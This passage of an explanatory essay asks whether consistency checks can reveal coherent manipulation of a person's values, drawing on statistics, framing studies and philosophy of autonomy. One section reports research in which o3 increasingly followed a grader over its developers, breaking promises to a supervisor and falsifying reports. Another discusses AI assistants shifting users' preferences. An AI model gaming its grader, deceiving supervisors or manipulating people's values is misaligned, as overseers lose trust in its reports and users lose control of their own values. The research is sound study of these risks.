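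It also shows that training could neither increase nor decrease the trait if none of the actions had it. So selection can favor coherent manipulation only if some of an AI's influence is already coherent, and whether any of it is remains untested.

The company's test is still useful, because total manipulation falls from 1,000 cases to about 126 after two rounds, and the number of coherent cases falls slightly too. Whether coherent cases later increase depends on what replaces the crude manipulation. If honest help scores 10 points, further training will favor coherent manipulation if it scores 12, but not if it scores 8. Coherent manipulation may well score lower than honest help, because it takes more work than changing a single answer.

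### What trained models show

There is evidence that training can lead a model to serve whatever scores it rather than the people it is meant to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model is reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-aligned one, so observing its behavior in that case doesn't distinguish the two.

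Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks to see whose wishes each followed.

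They applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
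|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. The late version mostly followed the grader, even when the leadership wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, which involved falsifying reports. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on neutral matters, such as single or double quotation marks. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

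The method identified the right party in most checks on models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users. On some coding tests, the increase in o3's reward-seeking was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of reward-seeking in other companies' models. For example, early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its answers to match.

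This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the motive in Bob's example, pursuing a high score even when the people in charge want something else. However, the graders in this study were programs, and the models did not try to change anyone's values. To manipulate the teacher, a reward-seeking assistant would also have to learn that changing her values raises its score. Even then, these results give no evidence that it would leave her with coherent preferences.

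### Influence without a motive

A well-aligned AI would have no reason to make people easier to satisfy. If the assistant's goal is for the teacher's life to go well by standards it can't alter, talking her out of missing her daughter achieves nothing. Armstrong's work on motivated value selection describes an "indifferent" agent, which has no incentive to manipulate how it gets its values. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 without safety training, so their results don't show that every trained model has a motive to make people easier to satisfy.

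But an AI can change people's preferences without aiming to. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but its behavior might still change people's preferences. Their definition of influence covers such side effects because it compares how a person's reward function develops with and without the AI, regardless of the AI's goal. The rule against rigging answers is narrower because it covers only changes that the AI can predict.

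In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) points out that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, but generally object to brainwashing. He asks what happens when such a conversation becomes the same thing as brainwashing. No AI has shown that power, but AI can already influence people unintentionally on a smaller scale. For example, GPT-4o shifted opinions on feminism without being assigned a position.

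It is unclear whether accidental changes would be coherent. But if the teacher consults an assistant every day about her daughter, her money and her house, it might nudge her views on all three in the same direction, because the same model answers every question. If millions of other people use that model, their values could all shift the same way, as Dai feared.

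## How much should a passed test reassure us?

The retired teacher has passed all of her assistant's tests. The assistant still doesn't know whether anyone has manipulated her, but it can ask how often people like her pass when they have been manipulated and how often they pass when they haven't. A pass is evidence against manipulation only if manipulated people pass less often than others. If both groups pass equally often, her result doesn't help the assistant tell whether she was manipulated, even if the test had hundreds of questions.

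Doctors have the same problem with a clear blood test, and they handle it with a likelihood ratio. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* defines the medical version as how much more likely a negative result is among people who have a condition than among people who don't. For a passed inconsistency test, the ratio is

LR = P(pass | manipulated) ÷ P(pass | not manipulated)

*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* explains, for a test of fluid on the brain, that a ratio below 1 lowers the probability of the condition and a ratio above 1 raises it. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. To use the ratio, you state the chance of manipulation as odds, multiply the odds by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 0.5 would give odds of 1 to 18, or 5.3 percent.

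### Three illustrations

Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and someone has manipulated 100 of them. The test flags a person when it finds a contradiction. The rates in the table are hypothetical.

| | Illustration 1 | Illustration 2 | Illustration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated people | 50 crudely, 50 coherently | 100 coherently | 100 coherently |
| Crude cases flagged | 80% | – | – |
| Coherent cases flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
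| Everyone else flagged | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Manipulated people who pass | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| Others who pass | 810 | 810 | 540 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.61 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chance of manipulation after a pass | 6.4% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Chance of manipulation after a flag | 33.3% | 10% | 2.7% |

In Illustration 1, the test misses 10 of the crude cases and 45 of the coherent ones. Since 810 of the other 900 people also pass, 55 of the 865 people who pass are manipulated, or 6.4 percent. That is a real improvement on the 10 percent chance before the test, but only for crude manipulation, where the chance falls from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. The chance of coherent manipulation rises slightly, from 5 percent to 5.2 percent.

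Repeating the test adds little reassurance. Even if each new test were independent of the last, the chance of manipulation would never fall below 5.3 percent. More tests would eventually remove the crude cases, but they would remove coherent cases and unmanipulated people at the same rate.

In Illustration 2, all the manipulation is coherent, and manipulated people contradict themselves exactly as often as everyone else. The chance that someone has been manipulated therefore stays at 10 percent after they pass the test.

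In Illustration 3, ordinary people are less consistent than manipulated ones, so a pass makes it more likely that someone has been manipulated. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule* gives the likelihood ratio for a negative result a range from 0 to 1, but this assumes that a test flags people who have the condition more often than people who don't. Here the test flags manipulated people less often than ordinary people, so a flag should reassure the assistant.

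Which illustration is closest to the truth depends partly on what share of manipulation is crude, which nobody has measured. It also depends on how often ordinary people contradict themselves, which researchers have measured many times.

### How often do ordinary people fail?

Framing affects even people with a lot of training in argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32 percent when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the others were 83 and 43 percent. So at least 47 percent of the philosophers and 40 percent of the others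 would have changed their choice with the wording.

The researchers told half of the participants to consider how they would respond to other descriptions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before each question. These people took much longer to answer but showed the same framing effect. Philosophers who called themselves experts on framing did no better.

A tester who questions the same person twice will find fewer contradictions than these figures suggest. Participants then read a similar story in the opposite frame, and their answers shifted toward those people usually give in the first frame. They seem to have carried over their first answer, even though one story was about a disease and the other about a nuclear meltdown.

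The disease problem is also an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If people are about evenly divided on a question, 0.50 means that changing the frame moves support by about 20 percentage points, and 0.22 means about 9.

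Those are net differences between groups, so people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons can't show how many individuals a frame has swayed, so they tested the same people in several frames. Their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. A test's result also depends on which frames the tester picks. *All framing effects are not created equal* reports that two classic measures of framing agree poorly with each other, so someone who resists framing on one may be swayed on the other.

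On spending, most people fail if the tester counts every violation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In an experiment with 22 choices about dividing money between two risky accounts, only 28.2 percent of them satisfied GARP, the rule against cycles in what people buy. Only 15.5 percent satisfied it in two years of buying meat and vegetables. (With just two categories of goods, this test is much harder to pass than one on a whole shopping basket.)

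Most of these violations were small. On average, the researchers had to shrink people's budgets by 5 or 6 percent to make the contradictions disappear. A test can therefore flag anywhere from a few percent to more than 80 percent of ordinary people, depending on how large a contradiction the tester overlooks. Finding the contradictions is fairly easy. In another set of household purchases, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) attributes only 7.7 percent of violations to longer chains of choices and the rest to direct clashes between two purchases.

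Customers who made consistent choices in the experiment were no more consistent than other customers in the supermarket, where their purchases depended on things like discounts and the season. So the teacher's assistant can't tell from how she buys vegetables how consistent she ought to be about her house.

People also change their answers over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again about a week later. Ten percent moved to the opposite side of the scale on a dilemma about a footbridge, and 20 percent did on one involving gas. A summary of the work, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), puts the average share who revised their verdict on a dilemma at 14 percent. If each answer changed independently at that rate, about 60 percent of people (1 − 0.86⁶)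 would revise at least one of six verdicts. The true figure is probably lower, because some people change their minds more than others.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar rates of changed answers when they asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These participants had passed every attention check and kept coming back, so less careful people might change their answers more.

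Age and education make some difference to how consistently people choose. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices between risky accounts. Budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions in their choices. The figure was 5.1 percentage points higher for older people than for younger ones, and 2.6 points higher for people with less education than for those with more. Education did not help the philosophers, though. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* reports mixed results from studies of whether a reflective style of thinking protects people from framing.

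The same test can therefore have a different likelihood ratio for the teacher than for a 20-year-old student. Likelihood ratios for medical tests also vary with the setting, earlier tests, and the patient's age and sex, according to *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*.

A strict test could realistically flag 40 percent of ordinary people, as in Illustration 3. That weakens the test even when half of the manipulation is crude. At that flag rate, if the other rates in Illustration 1 stay the same, a pass lowers the chance of manipulation from 10 to 9.2 percent, and a flag raises it to only 11.1 percent.

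### Are people with strong convictions unusually consistent?

Ordinary people often fail inconsistency tests, but a pass is evidence of manipulation only if coherently manipulated people fail less often. Nobody seems to have measured this in people known to have been indoctrinated, so the evidence comes from people with ordinary strong convictions.

In *Protected Values*, Tanner and Medin gave Northwestern University students four environmental problems, such as whether to vaccinate children who had drunk contaminated water. Each problem offered a sure outcome and a gamble, and described the results as either gains or losses. The researchers also asked about protected values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else.

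The 21 students with few protected values chose the sure outcome about 78 percent of the time when the problem described gains and 31 percent of the time when it described losses. For the 31 students with many protected values, the figures were about 62 and 56 percent. These students mostly wanted to act rather than do nothing, whatever the wording, and often explained that people have a duty to help. Someone who follows such a rule has less reason to care whether a problem describes lives saved or lives lost.

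This is the best evidence that Illustration 3 could occur, but it is one small study. Each student saw only one of the two frames, so the researchers couldn't check whether any individual was consistent. They also asked about protected values after the students had chosen, so the choices may have influenced what the students said they valued.

The kidney study fits the same pattern. Keswani and colleagues found that people who relied on fewer factors gave steadier answers. A person who cares only about how many children a patient has will rarely face a difficult trade-off, much as Armstrong's engineered fanatic would always know what she wanted. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that framing effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, so thinking that your mind is made up doesn't seem to be enough to make your answers steady.

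How much a passed test should reassure us may also depend on its subject. Two years of visits might leave the teacher with an unusually firm and well-rehearsed view about her house, but we have no reason to think they would change how she answers the disease problem. If manipulation does make people more consistent, we should look for the added consistency on the topic the manipulator cares about.

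Even then, unusual consistency would be weak evidence of manipulation. In Illustration 3, 540 of the 630 people who pass are not manipulated. Suppose a much stricter test passes 90 percent of the coherently manipulated and only 10 percent of everyone else. This test separates the two groups far better than any in the table, but 90 manipulated people and 90 others would pass it, so a person who passes has only an even chance of being manipulated. If 10 people in 1,000 were manipulated rather than 100, that chance would be about 8 percent.

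Those others could be consistent because they have strong principles, remember what they said last time, or have spent years thinking about their wills. They may also be following a simple rule. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who always puts all her money in the same account gets a perfect consistency score, even though that account will often pay less than the other. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so people should have treated them alike. When Choi and colleagues also checked for this, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

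An assistant must also avoid counting both results against her. If a pass makes manipulation more likely, a failure has to make it less likely, because the chances after each result, weighted by how often that result occurs, must average to the starting chance. In Illustration 3, the 63 percent of people who pass have a 14.3 percent chance of having been manipulated and the 37 percent who fail have a 2.7 percent chance, which gives a weighted average of 10 percent. Opponents of the new religions broke this rule when they counted both a convert's doubts and his certainty as signs of control.

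### What the test is good for

The case for running the test anyway is quite strong. It takes only a few questions and needs no baseline. In Illustration 1 it catches 40 of the 50 crude cases, and a person it flags is more than three times as likely to have been manipulated as one chosen at random.

It also makes the manipulator's job harder, because the acquaintance can't get away with changing just one of the teacher's answers. Changing the rest takes more visits and more arguments, and gives her sister more time to notice. A test that catches only lazy swindlers still protects people from lazy swindlers, who may well be the majority. (Training an AI against such a test is riskier, because the manipulation that survives is more likely to be coherent.)

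A failed test is a reason to look closer. It can't justify overruling the teacher, because 90 of the 135 people whom the test flags in Illustration 1 have not been manipulated, and the proportion would be higher with realistic rates of ordinary inconsistency. But if the assistant responds by asking her about the contradiction, a false alarm means only one slightly tedious conversation. The assistant can reduce false alarms by flagging only contradictions that are large for the question being asked, though it will then miss some smaller ones.

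The assistant should not drop any safeguard because someone passed the test. Suppose all 1,000 people want to give away their houses, and a lawyer who interviews them in private can spot 60 percent of the manipulated ones, whether or not they contradict themselves. If she interviews everyone, she finds 60 of the 100 manipulated people. If the assistant lets people who pass skip the interview and sends her only the 135 who failed, she finds 27, less than half as many. If she interviews everyone and then sees the 135 again, catching half of the 18 manipulated people she missed among them, she finds 69.

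## If the new preferences are coherent and endorsed, what makes them corrupted?

Anyone who counts manipulated people assumes that something has gone wrong with their preferences, whether or not a test can find it. A commenter on one of Dai's 2018 posts doubted this. When an image classifier mistakes a cat for a truck, we can see the error because we know what the picture shows. But a person's values are supposed to be the standard for judging an AI, so the commenter asked how a value system could be "misaligned with itself". Values might conflict with one another, but that seemed like a different problem to the commenter.

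After two years of visits, the teacher wants the acquaintance to have her house, can explain why, and is glad that she wants it. She could reasonably object if her assistant told her that these weren't her real values.

Dai had no definitive answer, but thought that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values that people learned as children, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value someone has because a cosmic ray hit their brain. The cosmic ray could still produce a coherent value. If something is wrong with that value, the problem seems to be its origin, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a value's origin matters.

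### Wanting to want it

Their debate is about autonomy, the capacity to live by one's own reasons and motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person's motives are really their own. The teacher is competent, so the question is whether her wish is authentic.

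On a structural view, whether a desire is corrupted depends on how it fits with the person's other present attitudes. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of this view, distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses an example of two addicts who will both take their drug whatever they think about it. One is happy to have the craving move him, while the other fights it and feels it is alien to her. Frankfurt would say that only the willing addict has made the desire his own.

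Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than autonomy, and Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, asking only that they be able to question whether they do. Dworkin also counted independence from manipulation as part of self-government, so Frankfurt's view is more purely structural.

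Frankfurt's view handles crude manipulation well. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, imagines that a psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie. Jill also barks at people in neckties, but in her culture mourners wear neckties and people greet mourners by barking. If Jack finds his urge ridiculous and annoying, he doesn't endorse it, so it isn't his own in Frankfurt's sense. The urge would also conflict with his answer if someone asked how he would like to greet his boss.

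But suppose the psychologist had also made Jack love barking and think it a mark of good character. Frankfurt accepted that if someone wholeheartedly supports the desire he acts on, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his moral responsibility is concerned (quoted in Mele, 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). But he also required the person's desires to be fairly well integrated with the rest of his psychology, because otherwise they are not genuinely his.

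That is close to the coherence that an inconsistency test checks for. On Frankfurt's view, if an acquaintance changes only the teacher's wish about the house, the new desire isn't fully hers, but it becomes hers if he also changes what she thinks of her daughter and her promise, so the thoroughness of the manipulation makes the planted desire her own. If Frankfurt is right, the test checks for roughly the right thing, and a pass is not false reassurance about her present values.

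Critics reply that a manipulator can plant the endorsement too. If the acquaintance has shaped how the teacher judges her own desires, her approval of the wish deserves no more trust than the wish itself, and asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same doubt again. Frankfurt's answer, as Talbert reports it, was that a decisive commitment applies at all the higher levels of approval at once. That may explain why she can stop asking, but a skilled enough manipulator could also produce that commitment in her.

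### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated this worry with a story in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she puts many other things ahead of philosophy and is happy with her broader life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, but ordinary persuasion has failed.

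Without telling either woman, the dean hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is so productive because of how she ranks her values. The dean then hires brainwashers, who install the same ranking in Beth and erase every value that competes with it. Beth is surprised to find that she enjoys her work much more and her social life much less. She supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. When she reflects carefully on her new values, she finds that they fully support long days of philosophy, and she embraces them as wholeheartedly as Ann embraces hers.

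Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitudes toward those values, yet it is natural to think that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that the dean produced Beth's. Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that only their histories can justify treating such "psychological twins", people with exactly similar minds, differently. On this historical view, whether a value is someone's own depends partly on how she came to have it. Mele defends the view, as did John Christman in the early 1990s.

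The case raises the same problem for theories of autonomy as for inconsistency tests. If Ann and Beth have the same present psychology and differ only in how it came about, they have the same chance of passing any inconsistency test, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1. On a structural theory, autonomy also depends only on present psychology, so either both women are autonomous or neither is. Defenders of the historical view therefore deny that autonomy supervenes on a person's current state of mind, as Mogensen puts it in *Once More Without Feeling*. They hold that two people can be in the same state of mind although only one of them is autonomous.

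In Mele's story the match is not quite complete, because Beth remembers her old life. Someone could ask her about it and learn that she used to value other things more. This memory provides a baseline, but it doesn't contradict her present values, because people do come to love things that once bored them. If she explains that she outgrew her old life, she is saying what someone who really had outgrown it would say.

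The story also helps with a dilemma that another commenter put to Dai. If people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless. If they can, their complete values never really go wrong, and an AI that models people accurately will be just as safe. The dilemma assumes that people can find the fault only by examining their values. Beth could never find it that way, but anyone who came across the brainwashers' invoice would know that her values had been tampered with.

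### Which histories are bad?

Everyone's values come from somewhere, so a historical view has to explain which origins count against a value. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a common answer, that manipulation bypasses a person's capacities for control over her mental life. On Mele's version, according to Weimer, someone is compelled to have a value, roughly, if bypassing these capacities gave her the value and left her practically unable to shed it. The capacities include assessing and revising one's principles, and adopting values after informed, critical reflection. Ann could use these capacities on her values as they developed, but the brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

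Upbringing is a problem for this account, because parents teach a two-year-old to share long before he can reflect critically on sharing. One reply is that he has hardly any capacity for critical reflection to bypass yet, and can reconsider the value when he is older. Most of the first children who grew up in the Unification Church left it, which suggests that they did reconsider what they had been taught.

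Some upbringings do seem to excuse people, though. Talbert mentions Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father figure was a vicious dictator and who can't recognize that his own acts are wrong. For Wolf, JoJo's present inability to understand moral reasons is what matters, and his childhood only explains that inability. Structural theorists can say the same about bad upbringings in general, so they don't need to appeal to history at all.

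David Shoemaker made a similar argument about victims of mind control, suggesting that they can't critically reflect on their implanted attitudes and change them. Weimer objects that the manipulator doesn't have to remove this ability, because he can make the new values so central that the victim normally starts from them when she evaluates everything else. Beth can still ask whether her dinner parties are worth the time, but she will judge them by what they do for her philosophy.

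Mele requires only that a value not have a bad history. He supports this with the case of Athena, an imaginary woman who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. Athena has no past, so her values have no good history, but Mele sees no reason they couldn't be her own if such a being is possible. This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, because the teacher shouldn't have to document where each of her values came from before her assistant will act on them.

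Mele's clearest cases involve a sudden change in values. In one, an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become nice receives a ruthless killer's values overnight, without her consent, and acts on them the next morning. Mele argues that people are not responsible for an action if recent manipulation suddenly and radically transformed their values, and if their old values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. It must also be true that any ability they had to act otherwise came from their new values.

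The teacher's change took two years, and her old values never ruled out being generous to a friend. This doesn't show that her wish is her own, because Mele presents his conditions as enough to remove responsibility, not as the only way to lose it. But much of the argument's appeal comes from how outrageous the overnight operation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether everyday manipulation does something similar to its victims on a smaller scale.

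Manipulation through conversation is harder to judge because conversation normally engages a person's reasoning. If the acquaintance tells the teacher the false story about her daughter and the developer, she may reflect on it carefully, but her reflection isn't informed, and Mele's account gives a reason to discount the resulting preferences. If he tells her only true things, but spends two years choosing which ones, it is much less clear that he has bypassed her reasoning.

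### Accepting that Beth's values are hers

A structural theorist can accept the verdict on Beth. Talbert does this with another of Mele's versions of the story, in which covert manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it is reasonable to blame her if she then maliciously injures someone, because the injury expresses real ill will, whatever its source. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* suggests that such a reversal might make someone less blameworthy, but that we should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame.

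This is plausible about blame, but the assistant has to decide whether to help. If the teacher writes her daughter a cruel letter, the daughter may be right to resent it, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should draw up the papers for the house. Frankfurt's remarks, too, are about whether people are responsible for what they do, which leaves open whether somebody wronged them. A structural theorist can condemn the dean for brainwashing Beth and the acquaintance for lying to the teacher, while holding that both women's present values are fully their own. On that view, "corrupted" describes what someone did to them, not their present condition.

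Historical theorists can't ignore a person's present condition. Weimer recounts Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the craving. The desire has a respectable origin, since she chose it, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it. An inconsistency test would work well on Alice because her craving conflicts with her judgment about what is best.

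### Would she reject it if she knew?

Christman proposed a way to consider history while leaving the verdict to the person. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his original 1991 conditions. A desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational, without self-deception, and free of influences that inhibit it. Beth does not meet these conditions, because she would surely have resisted if she had caught the brainwashers at work.

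Christman (1993) admitted two remaining problems in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele. The first is that what someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. The second is that a person can love being able to play the piano but hate her teacher's methods. If she would have resisted those lessons, the 1991 conditions seem to imply that her love of the piano isn't her own, which is hard to believe.

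Christman's later version, from 2009, avoids this. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes it in full. On this version, a value is authentic if the person would not be alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, under varied conditions and in light of how it actually arose, with nothing distorting her reflection. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that she couldn't keep the value as part of an acceptable story of her life. The pianist passes this test because she can resent the lessons and still treasure the music.

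But the change also alters who judges. Under the 1991 conditions, it is the person still being influenced, who may have most of her old values, while under the 2009 conditions, it is the person she has become by the end. Suppose Beth learns that the dean had her brainwashed. She may be horrified, or she may decide that he did her an enormous favor, since she now cares about philosophy more than anything else. Weimer argues that Christman's later approach will have trouble with psychological twins because Beth's present psychology determines her response.

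A manipulator could satisfy this condition by changing one more attitude. The acquaintance could convince the teacher that real friends sometimes have to push, and she might then hear the whole story of the past two years and feel only gratitude. Christman could answer that planted values distort her reflection. But to use that answer, we would need to know which values someone planted, and the condition was supposed to help us decide that.

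Even so, the condition would catch some manipulation that inconsistency tests miss. If the teacher learned that the acquaintance had invented the developer, she might well give up the wish, even though all her answers had been consistent until then.

Quante objects instead that the later condition is too weak. Christman rules out only deep alienation, in which a person can't present even a "minimally settled sense of herself" to others. Someone who has been coherently manipulated will have an unusually settled sense of herself. Quante would rather treat people as autonomous by default and let specific challenges overturn this. The teacher's wish would then count as her own unless there was a particular reason for doubt, such as evidence that the acquaintance lied. A contradiction in her answers might also be one, but passing the test would only leave the default in place.

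Other philosophers look at a person's situation instead. Some hold that she isn't autonomous while other people tightly constrain how she forms her preferences, even if she entered that situation willingly. This would count against the teacher's wish if the acquaintance had become almost the only person she saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such a requirement may reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist already approves of. A monk who willingly joined a strict order, for example, might not count as autonomous.

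### Changes that a person would allow

Writers on AI have looked for a standard that allows learning and rules out manipulation. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI could cause illegitimate ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues including Stuart Armstrong, calls for a new science of how AI changes what people want, and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation.

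Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes to be rid of it. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. A man might want to enjoy exercise but object to an app that secretly conditioned him to enjoy it. They think the method matters even when the result is welcome. They also observe that people seem to want their ethics to be consistent, which is a preference too. An inconsistency test checks whether a person's values meet that preference for consistency, but not whether those values formed in a way the person accepts.

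Franklin and colleagues draw on other writers to explain which methods are wrong. Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Ben Colburn objects to subliminal influence because people who don't know about it can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Franklin and colleagues write that on Colburn's account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine.

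Colburn's idea gives a good answer to the commenter who asked how values could be misaligned with themselves. Beth's values agree with each other, but she has a false belief about why she holds them. She thinks she outgrew her old life, when in fact the dean hired brainwashers. As in the story about the developer, an inconsistency test can't detect the false belief. But people are often wrong about where their preferences come from. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they had never made, and nobody would conclude that most human preferences are corrupt. For a preference to count as corrupt, the false belief probably has to hide something the person would object to.

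This has the same problem as Christman's later condition, because a manipulator can change what the teacher would object to. If the acquaintance has persuaded her that friends may steer one another without saying so, her preference-change preferences now permit what he did. To conclude that he violated them, the assistant would have to rely on the ones she had before he arrived. That would require a baseline, and an assistant that always deferred to her earlier standards would never let her improve them.

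### What is left to detect

Suppose the acquaintance's manipulation has been fully coherent. The table shows what each view implies about the teacher's wish.

| View | Is the wish her own? | What a passed inconsistency test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Structural (Frankfurt) | Yes, if she wholeheartedly endorses it | That her values fit together, which is much of what matters |
| Historical (Mele) | No, if he bypassed her control and left her unable to shed the wish | Nothing about how she got it |
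| Later non-alienation condition (Christman) | Yes, if she would keep it after learning how it arose | Nothing about how she would react to the truth |
| Preference-change preferences (Franklin and colleagues) | Not clearly, if he used a method she rejects | Nothing about the method |

On a purely structural view, then, the teacher's values may have no defect for the assistant to detect, although the acquaintance may still have lied to her. The original objection was that the test misses a hidden defect in her values, so it has its full force only if the origin of a value matters in itself. The case of Ann and Beth is a strong reason to think that it does, but the teacher's case is less clear because she was using her capacity to reflect throughout.

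Even if a value's origin matters, finding that a value was planted doesn't justify planting the old one back. If the dean repented and sent the brainwashers to restore Beth's old values overnight, they would bypass her control over her mind a second time, and this time they would act against someone who loves her work.

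## What other evidence could reveal a coherent manipulation?

Even if the teacher's answers no longer contradict each other, they may still contradict something else, such as a will she wrote five years ago or the facts about what her acquaintance told her. Her assistant could look for five kinds of such evidence, each of which requires information that inconsistency tests don't use.

### An earlier record

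The simplest approach is to compare what the teacher wants now with what she used to want. Her old ranking would have revealed the acquaintance's swap, which her 18 consistent answers did not. The record of her earlier preferences has to be older than the influence, so a will she made six months into his visits would be a poor baseline.

A record also shows every change that happens without manipulation, and such changes are often for the better, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. One of their examples is a news recommender that keeps a reader informed.

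Suppose manipulators have led 100 of 1,000 people to change their wills, and 30 percent of the other 900 have changed theirs for ordinary reasons, such as a birth or a quarrel. Comparing old and new wills would flag 370 people, of whom 27 percent were manipulated.

An unchanged will is more informative than a passed inconsistency test. In this example, nobody whose will is unchanged is a victim, whereas passing the test may not change the chance of coherent manipulation. But manipulation can also stop someone from changing their will. If the teacher had been about to change hers to leave the house to her sister, and her daughter had talked her out of it with a lie, the will would look the same as before.

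### What she would have wanted otherwise

It is better to compare the teacher's preferences with what she would want now if nobody had manipulated her. We can't observe this, so we have to estimate it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in a feed. A model is trained on records of what users saw and chose, and learns to predict how each user's preferences will change next. Designers can then simulate how a new recommender would change the same users' preferences before releasing it.

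They also need a baseline to compare the result with. Carroll and colleagues use two. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice. The second is how her preferences would have shifted naturally. Ideally, this means how they would change if she could take in all the available content, with no recommender choosing for her. Since nobody can do that, they simulate a recommender that shows items at random.

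If *x*ₜ is the item a user picks at step *t* and *u*ₜ represents her preferences, the item is worth *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ to her. If *u*′ₜ represents her preferences on the baseline path, the distance between the two paths is the expected sum of *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*′ₜ over all steps. The distance is large when she enjoys what she gets but would not have enjoyed it on the baseline path. If leaving the house to the acquaintance is worth 3 to the teacher now and would otherwise have been worth 0, that choice adds 3 to the distance.

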